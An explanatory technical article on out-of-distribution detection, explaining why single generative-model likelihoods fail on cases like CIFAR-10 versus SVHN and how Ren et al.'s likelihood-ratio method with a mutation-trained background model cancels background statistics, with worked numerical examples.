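# Likelihood-ratio methods for out-of-distribution detection and why they ignore the classifier

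## Classifiers, unfamiliar inputs and generative models

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. It matters most for classifiers, which give each input one label from a fixed list, because they label unfamiliar inputs just as they do familiar ones. Likelihood-ratio methods detect OOD inputs by comparing how probable an input is under two statistical models, one fitted to the normal data and one that stands for everything else. They flag the input when the ratio of the first probability to the second is low. This calculation does not use the classifier that the detector protects.

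A classifier can identify the kind of bacterium a short stretch of DNA came from, which helps in diagnosing infections such as sepsis. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) used this task to test out-of-distribution detection in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their classifiers had ten labels, each a genus with genomes on record before 2011, such as *Salmonella*, *Staphylococcus* and *Streptococcus*. The test data also included 250-letter fragments from 60 genera that entered the record after the start of 2016. None of the ten labels fits these fragments, but the classifier has no output for "none of these". Its ten probabilities must sum to one, so lowering the probability of one known genus raises the probability of at least one other.

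As a result, the classifier can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Machine Learning Models*, point out that the usual accuracy checks do not reveal this problem, because a classifier can score well on the classes in its training data and still confidently assign unknown bacteria to them. Ren and Liu's paper cites estimates that 60 to 80 percent of genomic sequences belong to bacteria nobody has yet identified.

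### What counts as out-of-distribution

Broadly, in-distribution data come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from some other source. Researchers often mean something narrower by OOD, and the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) separates several meanings.

In the most common meaning of the term, an input is OOD if its true class was not in the training data. The survey calls this semantic shift and gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. Ren and colleagues use this meaning in their work on bacteria, as do most benchmarks.

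A second meaning covers inputs whose class is familiar but whose appearance has changed, which the survey calls covariate shift. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) give the example of a classifier trained on photographs of dogs and then shown drawings of dogs. People disagree about whether a detector should flag the drawings. The label "dog" is still correct, and many engineers would rather have a classifier that labels the drawings correctly than a detector that rejects them.

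The third meaning is again the broad one, in which any difference in the distribution of inputs counts. Yang and colleagues think it suits high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a classifier should answer only for inputs like those in its training data.

The same input can be in-distribution under one of these definitions and OOD under another. A photograph of a dog breed that was missing from the training set is in-distribution under the new-class definition, because it shows a dog, but Valdenegro-Toro counts it as OOD. The terminology is also inconsistent, since the lecture notes use "feature shift" as another name for covariate shift and then include new classes under it.

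Yang and colleagues also define OOD inputs as those to which the model cannot or should not generalise. This definition depends on the model, whereas the others depend only on the data and the list of labels, so under those, two very different classifiers with the same training set would have the same OOD inputs.

OOD inputs also differ in how hard they are to detect. "Near" OOD inputs resemble the training data and "far" ones do not. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, Valdenegro-Toro lists CIFAR-100 (similar photographs, a hundred classes) as near and MNIST (handwritten digits) as far. Papers in this area also often use SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing). The bacteria are a harder case than most image pairs because the new genera sit between the known ones on the evolutionary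 tree.

### What a classifier learns and what a generative model learns

A classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the input x. A generative model, as the term is used here, learns p(x), the probability of the input, without needing labels.

Bayes' rule shows how much the first quantity leaves out. Suppose that there are only two genera, A and B, equally common, and that a certain 250-letter fragment has probability 10⁻¹⁶⁰ among fragments of A and 10⁻¹⁶⁴ among fragments of B. The probability of A given the fragment is then

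p(A|x) = 10⁻¹⁶⁰ / (10⁻¹⁶⁰ + 10⁻¹⁶⁴) ≈ 0.9999.

A perfectly trained classifier would therefore report genus A with 99.99 percent confidence, even though the fragment fits A badly and B even worse. Picking 250 letters at random from A, C, G and T would produce this fragment with probability 4⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵⁰·⁵, which is some three billion times the probability under genus A. The classifier's output reflects only how the two genera compare, while p(x) reflects how poorly both fit.

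An input's likelihood is the probability that a generative model gives it. For inputs made of discrete symbols, such as DNA letters or pixel values from 0 to 255, this is an ordinary probability. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) note in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that for continuous inputs it is a density, which can exceed one and gives a probability only when integrated over a region. Researchers call both "likelihood" and nearly always report the logarithm, because the raw numbers are too small for a computer to handle easily. Training adjusts the model's parameters to maximize the average log-likelihood of the training data.

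An autoregressive model computes the likelihood one piece at a time. It predicts the first symbol, then the second given the first, then the third given the first two, and multiplies the results. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂|x₁) + log p(x₃|x₁, x₂) + …

Suppose a model of DNA gives A a probability of 0.3 as the first letter, C a probability of 0.5 after A, and G a probability of 0.4 after AC. The likelihood of the sequence ACG is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06, and its natural logarithm is −1.20 − 0.69 − 0.92 = −2.81. Ren and colleagues used a recurrent neural network for these predictions. Its best guess for the next letter was right 45 percent of the time on fragments from the known genera, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Autoregressive models of images predict pixels one at a time in the same way.

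Normalizing flows and diffusion models are two other common kinds of generative model. A normalizing flow uses an invertible function to map the input to a point in a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. It computes the input's exact density from the density at that point and how much the function stretches or shrinks space around the input. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data in small steps, which lets it turn pure noise into a new sample. Its likelihoods are usually estimates or bounds.

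### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Almost every OOD detector consists of a score s(x) and a threshold λ. The score should be higher for more suspicious inputs, and the detector flags x when s(x) ≥ λ. Some methods give suspicious inputs lower scores instead, but a change of sign makes them equivalent. The score need not be a probability.

The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags as OOD. Lowering the threshold catches more OOD inputs but also flags more normal ones. Yang and colleagues instead treat normal inputs as the "positive" class, so a false positive in their survey is an OOD input that the detector lets through.

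Take three normal inputs with scores 1, 2 and 4, and three OOD inputs with scores 3, 5 and 6.

| Threshold | Normal inputs flagged (false positive rate) | OOD inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 2.5 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 1.5 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

No threshold separates the two groups perfectly, because the normal input with score 4 looks more suspicious than the OOD input with score 3. Someone who must avoid false alarms would choose a threshold of 4.5, and someone who must catch every OOD input would choose 2.5.

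Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs detected against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. In the example, the OOD input with score 3 scores higher than two of the three normal inputs, and those with scores 5 and 6 score higher than all three. The OOD input therefore has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.89. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A value far below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score normal inputs as more suspicious than OOD ones.

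A detector with a high AUROC can still raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that one input in a thousand is OOD and that a detector catches 95 percent of OOD inputs at a false positive rate of 5 percent. Among a thousand inputs, it will raise about fifty false alarms and usually one correct one. The AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common OOD inputs are.

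### Flagging inputs of low density

Christopher Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* combined a generative model with a threshold to detect novel inputs, which Bishop identified as an important source of errors. Companies hesitated to use neural networks because nobody could show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. Bishop described a way to measure novelty and tested it on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. Smyth (1993), in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, had suggested a similar arrangement for detecting faults in machinery, with a density model of the inputs alongside the classifier.

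Nalisnick and colleagues give the modern form of the rule, which is to fit a generative model to the training inputs and refuse to make a prediction for any new input whose density under that model is below a threshold. The corresponding score is s(x) = −log p(x). An engineer needs only normal data to set the threshold. For a false positive rate of 5 percent, the threshold is the score that 5 percent of held-out normal inputs reach or exceed.

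The rule assumes that low-density inputs are unlike the training data, and that a classifier is probably unreliable on such inputs because it saw few examples of them in training. The first assumption seems almost true by definition, though Nalisnick and colleagues found that modern generative models often give OOD images a higher likelihood than normal ones. The second assumption is about the classifier, and the score does not test it. A classifier may handle drawings of dogs well without having seen one in training. It may also fail on an input that closely resembles its training data, and an attacker can search for such inputs.

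### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered so that a particular classifier gets it wrong. The standard version starts from an ordinary input x and adds a small change δ. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of work on both problems, define it by two conditions:

x′ = x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

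Here f is the classifier and ε limits the size of the change δ. Under one common measure of size, no pixel may change by more than ε, and if ε is small enough, a person sees no difference between the two images. Attackers often find δ by computing how the classifier's error responds to each pixel, then changing the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error.

The second condition contains f, so an input is adversarial only relative to some classifier. For example, if inputs are pairs of numbers, one classifier might answer "yes" when the first number is above 0.5, and another when the second number is above 0.5. Both correctly answer "yes" to (0.52, 0.90). Changing the input to (0.48, 0.90) flips the first classifier's answer but not the second's, so the altered pair is an adversarial example for the first classifier but not for the second. In practice, attacks made against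 one neural network often work on others with similar training, but the definition doesn't guarantee this.

Surveys tend to treat adversarial examples as changes in the data. Yang and colleagues and Karunanayake and colleagues both list them as a form of covariate shift, alongside changes of style, and Karunanayake and colleagues place them closer to the training data than any other kind of shift. These descriptions cover how far the input has moved but leave out why the attacker chose that direction, which depends on the classifier f.

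An attacker can also target the detector instead of the classifier, which Karunanayake and colleagues treat as a separate problem. The attacker uses the detector's score, rather than the classifier's error, to make an OOD input pass as normal or to make the detector reject a normal one.

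## Why the likelihood under one model is a poor detector

In 2018, two groups found that a generative model can give unfamiliar images a much higher likelihood than images like those in its training data. Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a normalizing flow for images, on the CIFAR-10 photographs and found that it gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to the photographs.

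The results are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Held-out CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, and SVHN images of house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, or a factor of about 2³³⁰⁰ in density. A detector that flags low-density inputs would therefore fail to flag the SVHN images.

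*WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) tested the likelihood from a single Glow model as an OOD score. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.075, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The same model did well on other OOD data, with an AUROC of 0.938 for small photographs from ImageNet (a large collection of everyday images) and 1 for random noise.

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal in other pairs of datasets. A model trained on Fashion-MNIST clothing gave higher likelihoods to MNIST digits, and a model trained on CelebA celebrity faces gave higher likelihoods to SVHN house numbers. The reversal also appeared in PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, and in a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. It did not occur in both directions, however. A Glow model trained on SVHN did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10.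 Neither stopping training early nor averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models helped.

The problem persists in newer kinds of model. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pixels, and it also gave SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10.

### The same reversal with two Gaussians

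Even a perfect model can show this reversal. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) gives an example in which the input is a single number. Normal data come from N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, which the model has learned exactly. OOD data come from N(0, ε²), where ε is small, so they cluster tightly around zero.

The model's log-likelihood for an input x is

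log p(x) = −½ log 2π − x²/2.

The average of x² is 1 for normal data and ε² for OOD data, so the expected log-likelihoods are

- normal data: −½ log 2π − 1/2
- OOD data: −½ log 2π − ε²/2.

The average for OOD data is larger whenever ε is below 1. With ε = 0.1, the averages are about −1.42 for normal data and −0.92 for OOD data. The AUROC is (2/π) arctan ε, which is about 0.06 for this ε and close to what Choi and colleagues measured on real images.

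Zhang and Wischik conclude that a low p(x) is a reasonable sign of an outlier, a value that the normal source rarely produces. But it is a poor way to tell two sources apart, because a second source may produce values that are unremarkable for the first. In the example, no single value near zero is strange, but a source that produces only such values clearly differs from the normal one.

Nalisnick and colleagues think that something similar happens with images. They approximated log p(x) by a quadratic function around the average image. If the OOD data q and the training data p* have the same average, the difference in expected log-likelihood is roughly

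E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_p*)],

where H contains the second derivatives of log p at the average image, Σ_q and Σ_p* are the covariances of the two datasets, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. In the two-Gaussian example H is −1, and the formula gives exactly (1 − ε²)/2.

SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values, but SVHN varies less in all three colour channels. For a simplified Glow that stretches space by the same amount everywhere, the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the model's parameters are. This would explain why averaging several models did not help. The approximation is crude, but it correctly predicted that moving every pixel value closer to mid-grey would raise the likelihood of images from both datasets.

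### Typical sets

In high dimensions, a model can almost never generate samples near its point of highest density. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the density is highest at the origin, but nearly all samples lie at a distance of about √d from it. The squared distance is a sum of d squared coordinates that average 1 each, so it stays close to d. With 3,072 dimensions, as in a CIFAR-10 image, samples lie about 55.4 from the origin, and the distance rarely differs from this by more than 2.

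This happens because the probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume. A ball of radius 55.4 has about 10⁹²⁵ times the volume of a ball with half that radius. The density at the surface of the larger ball is only about 10⁵⁰⁰ times lower than at the surface of the smaller one, so the extra volume far outweighs the lower density.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using a Test for Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed that the reversal occurs because house numbers may have a high density under the CIFAR-10 model but lie outside its typical set, the set of inputs whose log-likelihood is close to the average for the distribution. This would also explain why the model never generates house numbers.

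Their test flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. It takes a batch of M inputs and computes

| −(1/M) Σ log p(x̃ₘ) − Ĥ |,

where the x̃ₘ are the inputs in the batch and Ĥ is the average of −log p(x) over the training data. If the result exceeds a threshold, the test flags the whole batch. The threshold comes from many random batches of held-out normal data.

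With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42 percent of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, with false alarms on about 1 percent of normal batches. Larger batches help because averaging smooths out the differences between individual images. A detector that protects a classifier usually has to judge each input separately, which is harder. The test also failed when normal and OOD likelihoods had nearly the same distribution, as with a model trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10, and no batch size helps in that case.

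Other results suggest that typicality is not the full explanation. Choi and colleagues tried a score based on the Gaussian picture, in which an input is suspicious if Glow maps it far from the sphere of radius 55.4. The score reached an AUROC of 0.744 on SVHN but 0.229 on CelebA. Glow did not map even the CIFAR-10 images onto that sphere.

Choi and colleagues also trained five Glow models and scored each input by its average log-likelihood minus the variance of the log-likelihood across the five. The AUROC for SVHN rose from 0.075 to 1 (rounded). In a simple Gaussian test, this score was also highest at the origin, so it should not be able to detect atypical points. It apparently worked because the log-likelihood varied more across the five models for house numbers than for photographs, which suggests that their density estimates for house numbers were unreliable.

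The definition of a typical set has its own problems. Suppose a coin lands heads 75 percent of the time. In 100 flips, the most probable single sequence is all heads, but nearly every run has around 75 heads, so all heads is not in the typical set. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) points out that one could replace one of the 75-heads sequences in the typical set with the all-heads sequence. The new set would be the same size and slightly more probable, so size and total probability give no reason to exclude all heads.

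*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) notes that the origin of a Gaussian is highly atypical when measured by distance from the centre, but typical when measured by the average of the coordinates, because that average is close to zero for nearly every sample.

### Estimation error

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the trained models. They assume that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have disjoint supports, meaning that no image can come from both distributions. Under this assumption, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give SVHN's house numbers a density of zero, and its likelihood would separate the two datasets perfectly.

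They show with a simple calculation that a tiny error is enough to reverse the ranking. Suppose that there are a million possible normal images, all equally probable, and ten thousand possible OOD images with a true probability of zero. A model wrongly moves 1 percent of the total probability from the normal images to the OOD ones. The probabilities are then:

| | True probability of each image | Model's probability of each image |
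|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 10⁻⁶ | 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ |
| OOD images | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

Every OOD image now has a higher likelihood than every normal one, so the AUROC is zero. The average log-likelihood of normal images has barely changed, from −13.8155 to −13.8255, and 99 percent of the images the model generates are still normal. If there were only a hundred possible OOD images, moving 0.01 percent of the probability to them would also make the AUROC zero. Such an error would barely affect the usual measures of a generative model, its likelihood on held-out data and the quality of its samples.

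The calculation requires there to be far fewer OOD images than normal ones. Zhang and colleagues think this is plausible for house numbers and digits, because there are many more ways to arrange pixels into a textured picture than into a smooth one. They also trained PixelCNN++ with an added penalty on the likelihood of OOD images, which removed the reversal while keeping the likelihoods of normal images high. This shows that the model could represent a better solution than ordinary training had found.

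As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can test the assumption that the supports are disjoint. If the supports overlap, some of the reversal would remain even with a perfect model, as in the two-Gaussian example. The disagreement among the five Glow models is evidence that estimation error causes much of the reversal for SVHN, but it does not rule out other causes.

### Image complexity and the choice of coordinates

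Serrà and colleagues proposed that image complexity is the cause, and Zhang and Wischik summarise their argument. Complex images tend to have low likelihoods, and realistic normal images tend to be complex, so simpler images from other datasets get higher likelihoods. The link is clearest in an autoregressive model, which can predict the next pixel accurately when the image is smooth. Single-colour images are the extreme case. Nalisnick and colleagues measured 0.589 bits per dimension for them under their CIFAR-10 model, a far higher likelihood than for real photographs.

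Image complexity predicts well which dataset gets the higher likelihood. It accounts for why house numbers and digits get high likelihoods, why random noise gets a low one, and why a model trained on SVHN does not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN. It is also compatible with estimation error, since complexity could describe where the errors occur. Ren and colleagues emphasise the similar influence of background statistics.

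Densities also depend on the coordinates used to describe the input. If x has a standard Gaussian distribution, its density is 0.352 at x = 0.5 and 0.054 at x = 2. Suppose y = g(x), where g is an increasing function with slope 10 at the first point and slope 1 at the second. The density of y is the density of x divided by the slope, which gives 0.035 and 0.054. The first point now looks more suspicious than the second, although y carries the same information as x. For images, recording brightness on a different scale could have this effect.

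Le Lan and Dinh argued from such examples that density alone may be of limited use for detecting anomalies. Zhang and colleagues replied that a change of coordinates cannot give a positive density to a point where the density was zero, so a perfect model would still separate data with disjoint supports. Coordinates also cannot explain why PixelCNN showed the same reversal, because it gives ordinary probabilities to discrete pixel values, and these do not change when the values are relabeled.

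*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proves that using low density as the score gives the highest achievable AUROC in one special case, when the OOD data are spread uniformly over the region where normal data can occur. This result depends on the coordinates too, because data that are uniform in one set of coordinates are usually not uniform in another.

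### Whether a better density model helps

A more accurate model of the normal data can be worse at detecting OOD data, so estimation error is not the only problem. Li and colleagues give a simple example with normal data from N(0, 1) and OOD data from N(2, 1). The model is N(μ, 1), where only the mean μ can vary. The correct value, μ = 0, gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Moving μ far to the left makes the model useless as a description of the normal data but raises the AUROC to about 0.92. The AUROC rises because the detector now flags only large values, which is where the OOD data are, instead of values far from zero on both sides.

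They then looked for the same conflict in practice:

- **Gaussian mixtures.** They described ImageNet photographs by the internal features of a ResNet-50 classifier and fitted a Gaussian to each class. They then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary together. The fit became steadily worse, while detection of photographs from unseen classes became steadily better.
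- **Normalizing flows.** They trained RealNVP flows of different sizes on CelebA faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows with the worst likelihoods detected poorly, but beyond a certain point further gains in likelihood lowered the AUROC.
- **A diffusion model.** They tested the Diffusion Transformer, a large image generator trained on ImageNet, with its training loss as the score. It did reasonably well on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, but failed badly on close-up photographs of textures. It could often reconstruct the textures accurately from noisy versions, though it had never trained on them.

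Zhang and colleagues had found a smaller effect of this kind. They treated one Glow model as the true source of the data and trained a second on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fitted worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but detected CelebA faces slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96.

Li and colleagues suggest that density models capture distinctions that are irrelevant to the task. In their example, the normal data contain a thousand breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so an accurate model of the breeds would make every dog look more suspicious than any cat, which doesn't help detect objects that are neither.

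### Likelihood on learned representations

A possible remedy is to compute the likelihood from something other than pixels. Ding and colleagues pass each image through a pretrained encoder, a neural network that turns it into a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers and tends to give similar lists to images with similar content. They then train a small diffusion model on the lists for normal images and use it to compute the likelihood of each new image's list.

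The experiments used ImageNet as the normal data, and the results are averaged over four OOD datasets. All four encoders in this table are vision transformers, a common type of image network. The detector itself used no labels.

| Pretraining of the encoder | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Classification on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet | 0.952 |
| DINOv2, without labels | 0.932 |
| DINO, without labels | 0.872 |
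| MAE, which reconstructs hidden parts of images | 0.638 |

In this setting, likelihood can compete with other methods. With the best encoder, it did better than the distance to the nearest training examples, which reached an AUROC of 0.925. The two were almost equal with DINOv2, and distance did better with a ResNet-50 encoder, at 0.897 against 0.832 for likelihood. The choice of encoder mattered much more than the choice of score. Even at an AUROC of 0.952, a threshold that wrongly flags 5 percent of normal images misses about 23 percent of OOD images.

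Ding and colleagues also found that diffusion models that fit the DINOv2 representations better were better at detecting OOD images, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found with Gaussian mixtures. The two experiments used different encoders, density models and OOD data, so both results can be correct. Together, they suggest that a better fit helps only when the representation already separates normal from OOD inputs.

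Similar datasets remain difficult to tell apart by likelihood. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the internal features of a ResNet-18 classifier. The diffusion model's likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.869 with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as OOD, and 0.731 with the roles reversed.

### Diffusion detectors in 2026

Many detectors based on a single diffusion model use reconstruction error instead of likelihood. They add noise to an image, let the model remove it, and measure how far the result is from the original. The idea is that a model trained on normal images should restore those best. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show that this score can reverse for much the same reason as the likelihood. They split the average difference in error between OOD and normal inputs into two parts:

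- how much harder the OOD inputs are to restore, even for a denoiser designed for them, which is negative if they are easier
- the extra error from using a denoiser designed for normal data, which is never negative.

The two Gaussians from earlier show how the first part can outweigh the second. We add standard Gaussian noise to each input and use the best denoiser for N(0, 1), which halves the noisy value. With ε = 0.1, the average squared error is 0.50 for normal data and 0.25 for OOD data. The OOD values are much easier to restore, which contributes −0.49 to the difference (OOD error minus normal error), while using a denoiser unsuited to them adds only 0.24.

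Javid and colleagues therefore also measure how strongly the diffusion model's internal features respond to small changes in the noisy image. Their detector, DUO, combines this sensitivity with the reconstruction error and needs only unlabelled normal images to choose its settings. Across twelve pairs of datasets, it improved the average AUROC by about 6 percentage points over the strongest earlier method, EigenScore, and ran more than thirty times faster. Reconstruction error alone gave heavily overlapping scores for CelebA faces and SVHN house numbers.

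## How the ratio of two generative models works

A likelihood ratio compares how likely the same input is under two distributions. When both densities are known, the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) shows that their ratio is the best way to combine them. In practice nobody knows the density of the OOD data, so every method needs a substitute for it.

### Choosing between two known sources

Suppose each input comes either from the normal source, with density p_in, or from one particular OOD source, with density p_out. Zhang and Wischik treat detection as a hypothesis test between these two explanations. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the test that catches the most OOD inputs at a given false positive rate flags x when p_out(x)/p_in(x) exceeds a threshold.

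A case with only four possible inputs shows why it holds.

| Input | p_in | p_out | p_out/p_in |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| c | 0.10 | 0.60 | 6 |
| d | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

Flagging an input adds its p_in to the false positive rate and its p_out to the share of OOD inputs caught. If the false positive rate may not exceed 10 percent, flagging c is best, and it catches 60 percent of OOD inputs. A detector that flags the inputs with the lowest density under p_in would flag a and b instead, with the same false positive rate, and catch only 5 percent of OOD inputs.

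The general proof uses the same accounting. Let A be the set of inputs where p_out(x) > τ p_in(x), and let B be the set that some other detector flags, with a false positive rate (FPR) no higher than that of A. Inputs in both sets make no difference to the comparison. On inputs that are only in A, p_out is more than τ times p_in, and on inputs that are only in B it is at most τ times p_in. Therefore

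TPR(A) − TPR(B) ≥ τ [FPR(A) − FPR(B)] ≥ 0,

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs caught.

The AUROC is the average true positive rate over all false positive rates. Since the ratio gives the highest possible true positive rate at each false positive rate, it also gives the highest possible AUROC. In the earlier example of two Gaussians with ε = 0.1, the ratio flags values close to zero, and the AUROC rises from 0.06 to 0.94. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, add that the ratio remains the best score when the two kinds of error are weighted differently. If c₁ is the weight on the false positive rate and c₂ the weight on the share of OOD inputs missed, the best threshold for p_out/p_in is c₁/c₂.

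Bayes' rule leads to the same score. If a share α of all inputs is OOD, then

P(OOD | x) = 1 / (1 + [(1 − α)/α] × p_in(x)/p_out(x)).

The probability that an input is OOD rises with p_out/p_in, so α affects where to put the threshold but not which of two inputs is more likely to be OOD. When one input in a thousand is OOD, an input that is 100 times more probable under p_out than under p_in still has only a 9 percent chance of being OOD. The ratio would have to reach 999 for an even chance.

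Papers on generative models usually turn the ratio over and take its logarithm:

LLR(x) = log p_in(x) − log p_out(x).

A low LLR is then the suspicious one.

The lemma guarantees the best detection only for inputs from the p_out in the formula. A deployed detector will meet inputs from many sources its designers did not foresee, so p_out has to be a proxy distribution. Researchers have tried many proxies. Ren and colleagues made likelihood ratios popular for deep generative models in 2019 with a proxy that added random errors to the normal data. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) uses a general-purpose language model.

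### Background features that dominate the likelihood

Ren and colleagues first trained a generative model on DNA fragments from ten known bacterial genera. Its likelihood barely separated these fragments from those of new genera, with an AUROC of 0.626.

The likelihood depended heavily on a fragment's GC-content, the percentage of its letters that are G or C. GC-content ranges from 16.5 to 75 percent across bacteria, and related groups tend to have similar values. A fragment from an unknown genus could therefore get a high likelihood because of its GC-content, even if it contained none of the patterns characteristic of the known genera.

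Ren and Lakshminarayanan found a similar effect in a PixelCNN++ model trained on Fashion-MNIST clothing. An image's log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its proportion of zero-valued pixels, which are the empty pixels around the object. The images with the highest likelihoods were mostly sandals among the clothes and 1s among the MNIST digits. They attribute the digits' higher likelihoods to the fact that digits leave more of the image empty than clothes do.

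### Cancelling the background

The method treats every input as having two parts. The background part, x_B, reflects general statistics of the population, such as GC-content or empty pixels. The semantic part, x_S, contains patterns specific to the normal data, such as the shape of a shirt or a DNA motif (a short sequence with a particular function). Each position belongs to one part or the other, but the assignment is not observed.

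If the two parts are independent, the likelihood is a product:

p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S).

Ideally, a detector would use only p(x_S). Since it cannot tell which positions belong to x_S, Ren and colleagues train a second generative model, the background model p₀, and take the ratio of the two:

LLR(x) = log [p(x_B) p(x_S)] − log [p₀(x_B) p₀(x_S)].

They then assume that both models describe the background equally well, so that p(x_B) ≈ p₀(x_B). These terms cancel, which leaves

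LLR(x) ≈ log p(x_S) − log p₀(x_S).

They also assume that p is more concentrated on the semantic patterns of the normal data than p₀ is. A normal input then gets a higher semantic probability from p than from p₀, which makes its LLR positive, while an input without those patterns gets no such advantage.

For an autoregressive model, the argument does not require the background and semantic parts to be independent. The log-likelihood is a sum over positions, each predicted from all the positions before it, so it can be divided into background and semantic terms without that assumption. The background terms cancel as long as the two models make nearly the same predictions at the background positions.

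### A worked example

For example, a normal input and an OOD input might each have 100 positions, of which 90 are background and 10 are semantic. The normal input has a fairly unpredictable background, and the full model p and the background model both give each of its background positions a probability of 0.5. The OOD input has a simpler background, and both models give each of its background positions a probability of 0.7. At each semantic position, p gives 0.8 for the normal input and 0.2 for the OOD input, while the background model gives 0.3 for both.

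| | Normal input | OOD input |
|---|---|---|
| Background positions, both models | 90 × log 0.5 = −62.4 | 90 × log 0.7 = −32.1 |
| Semantic positions, full model | 10 × log 0.8 = −2.2 | 10 × log 0.2 = −16.1 |
| Semantic positions, background model | 10 × log 0.3 = −12.0 | 10 × log 0.3 = −12.0 |
| Log-likelihood under the full model | −64.6 | −48.2 |
| Log-likelihood under the background model | −74.4 | −44.1 |
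| LLR | +9.8 | −4.1 |

The full model alone ranks the two inputs in the wrong order. Its semantic terms are 13.9 higher for the normal input, but its background terms are 30.3 higher for the OOD input. Subtracting the second log-likelihood removes the background terms and corrects the order.

The cancellation must be quite exact, because small differences add up over many positions. If the background model gave the OOD input's background positions a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.7, the input's LLR would rise by 90 × log(0.7/0.6) ≈ 13.9 to +9.8. This is the same as the normal input's LLR, so the ratio could no longer tell the two apart.

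### Training the background model

The background model has the same architecture as the full model, but its training data contain random errors. The procedure, which Ren and colleagues compare to genetic mutation, is as follows:

1. Train the full model p on the normal data.
2. Go through every position of every training input and select it with probability μ, the mutation rate.
3. Replace each selected value with a random one, from the four letters for DNA or the 256 possible values for a pixel.
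4. Train the background model p₀ on the altered data.
5. For a new input, compute log p(x) − log p₀(x), and flag the input if the result is below a threshold.

The method takes twice as long as using a single generative model. *MLR-OOD*, a later study of the same bacteria task by Bai, Ren and Sun, reports that one training run on 250-letter fragments takes about 105 hours on a V100 graphics processor.

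Random errors damage specific patterns much more than they damage general statistics. With μ = 0.2, the procedure replaces about 50 letters in a 250-letter fragment with random ones, which changes about 38 of them because a random letter sometimes matches the original. A particular 20-letter pattern has a 4 percent chance of staying intact (0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.04). But if 60 percent of the letters in the original data are G or C, 58 percent still are in the altered data.

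If the mutation rate is too low, the background model learns the same patterns as the full model and the LLR is close to zero for every input. If it is too high, the background model fails to learn even the background. Ren and colleagues optionally add a weight penalty to the background model's training, equal to λ times the sum of its squared parameters. The penalty makes the model less likely to memorise details, so it has a similar effect to noise.

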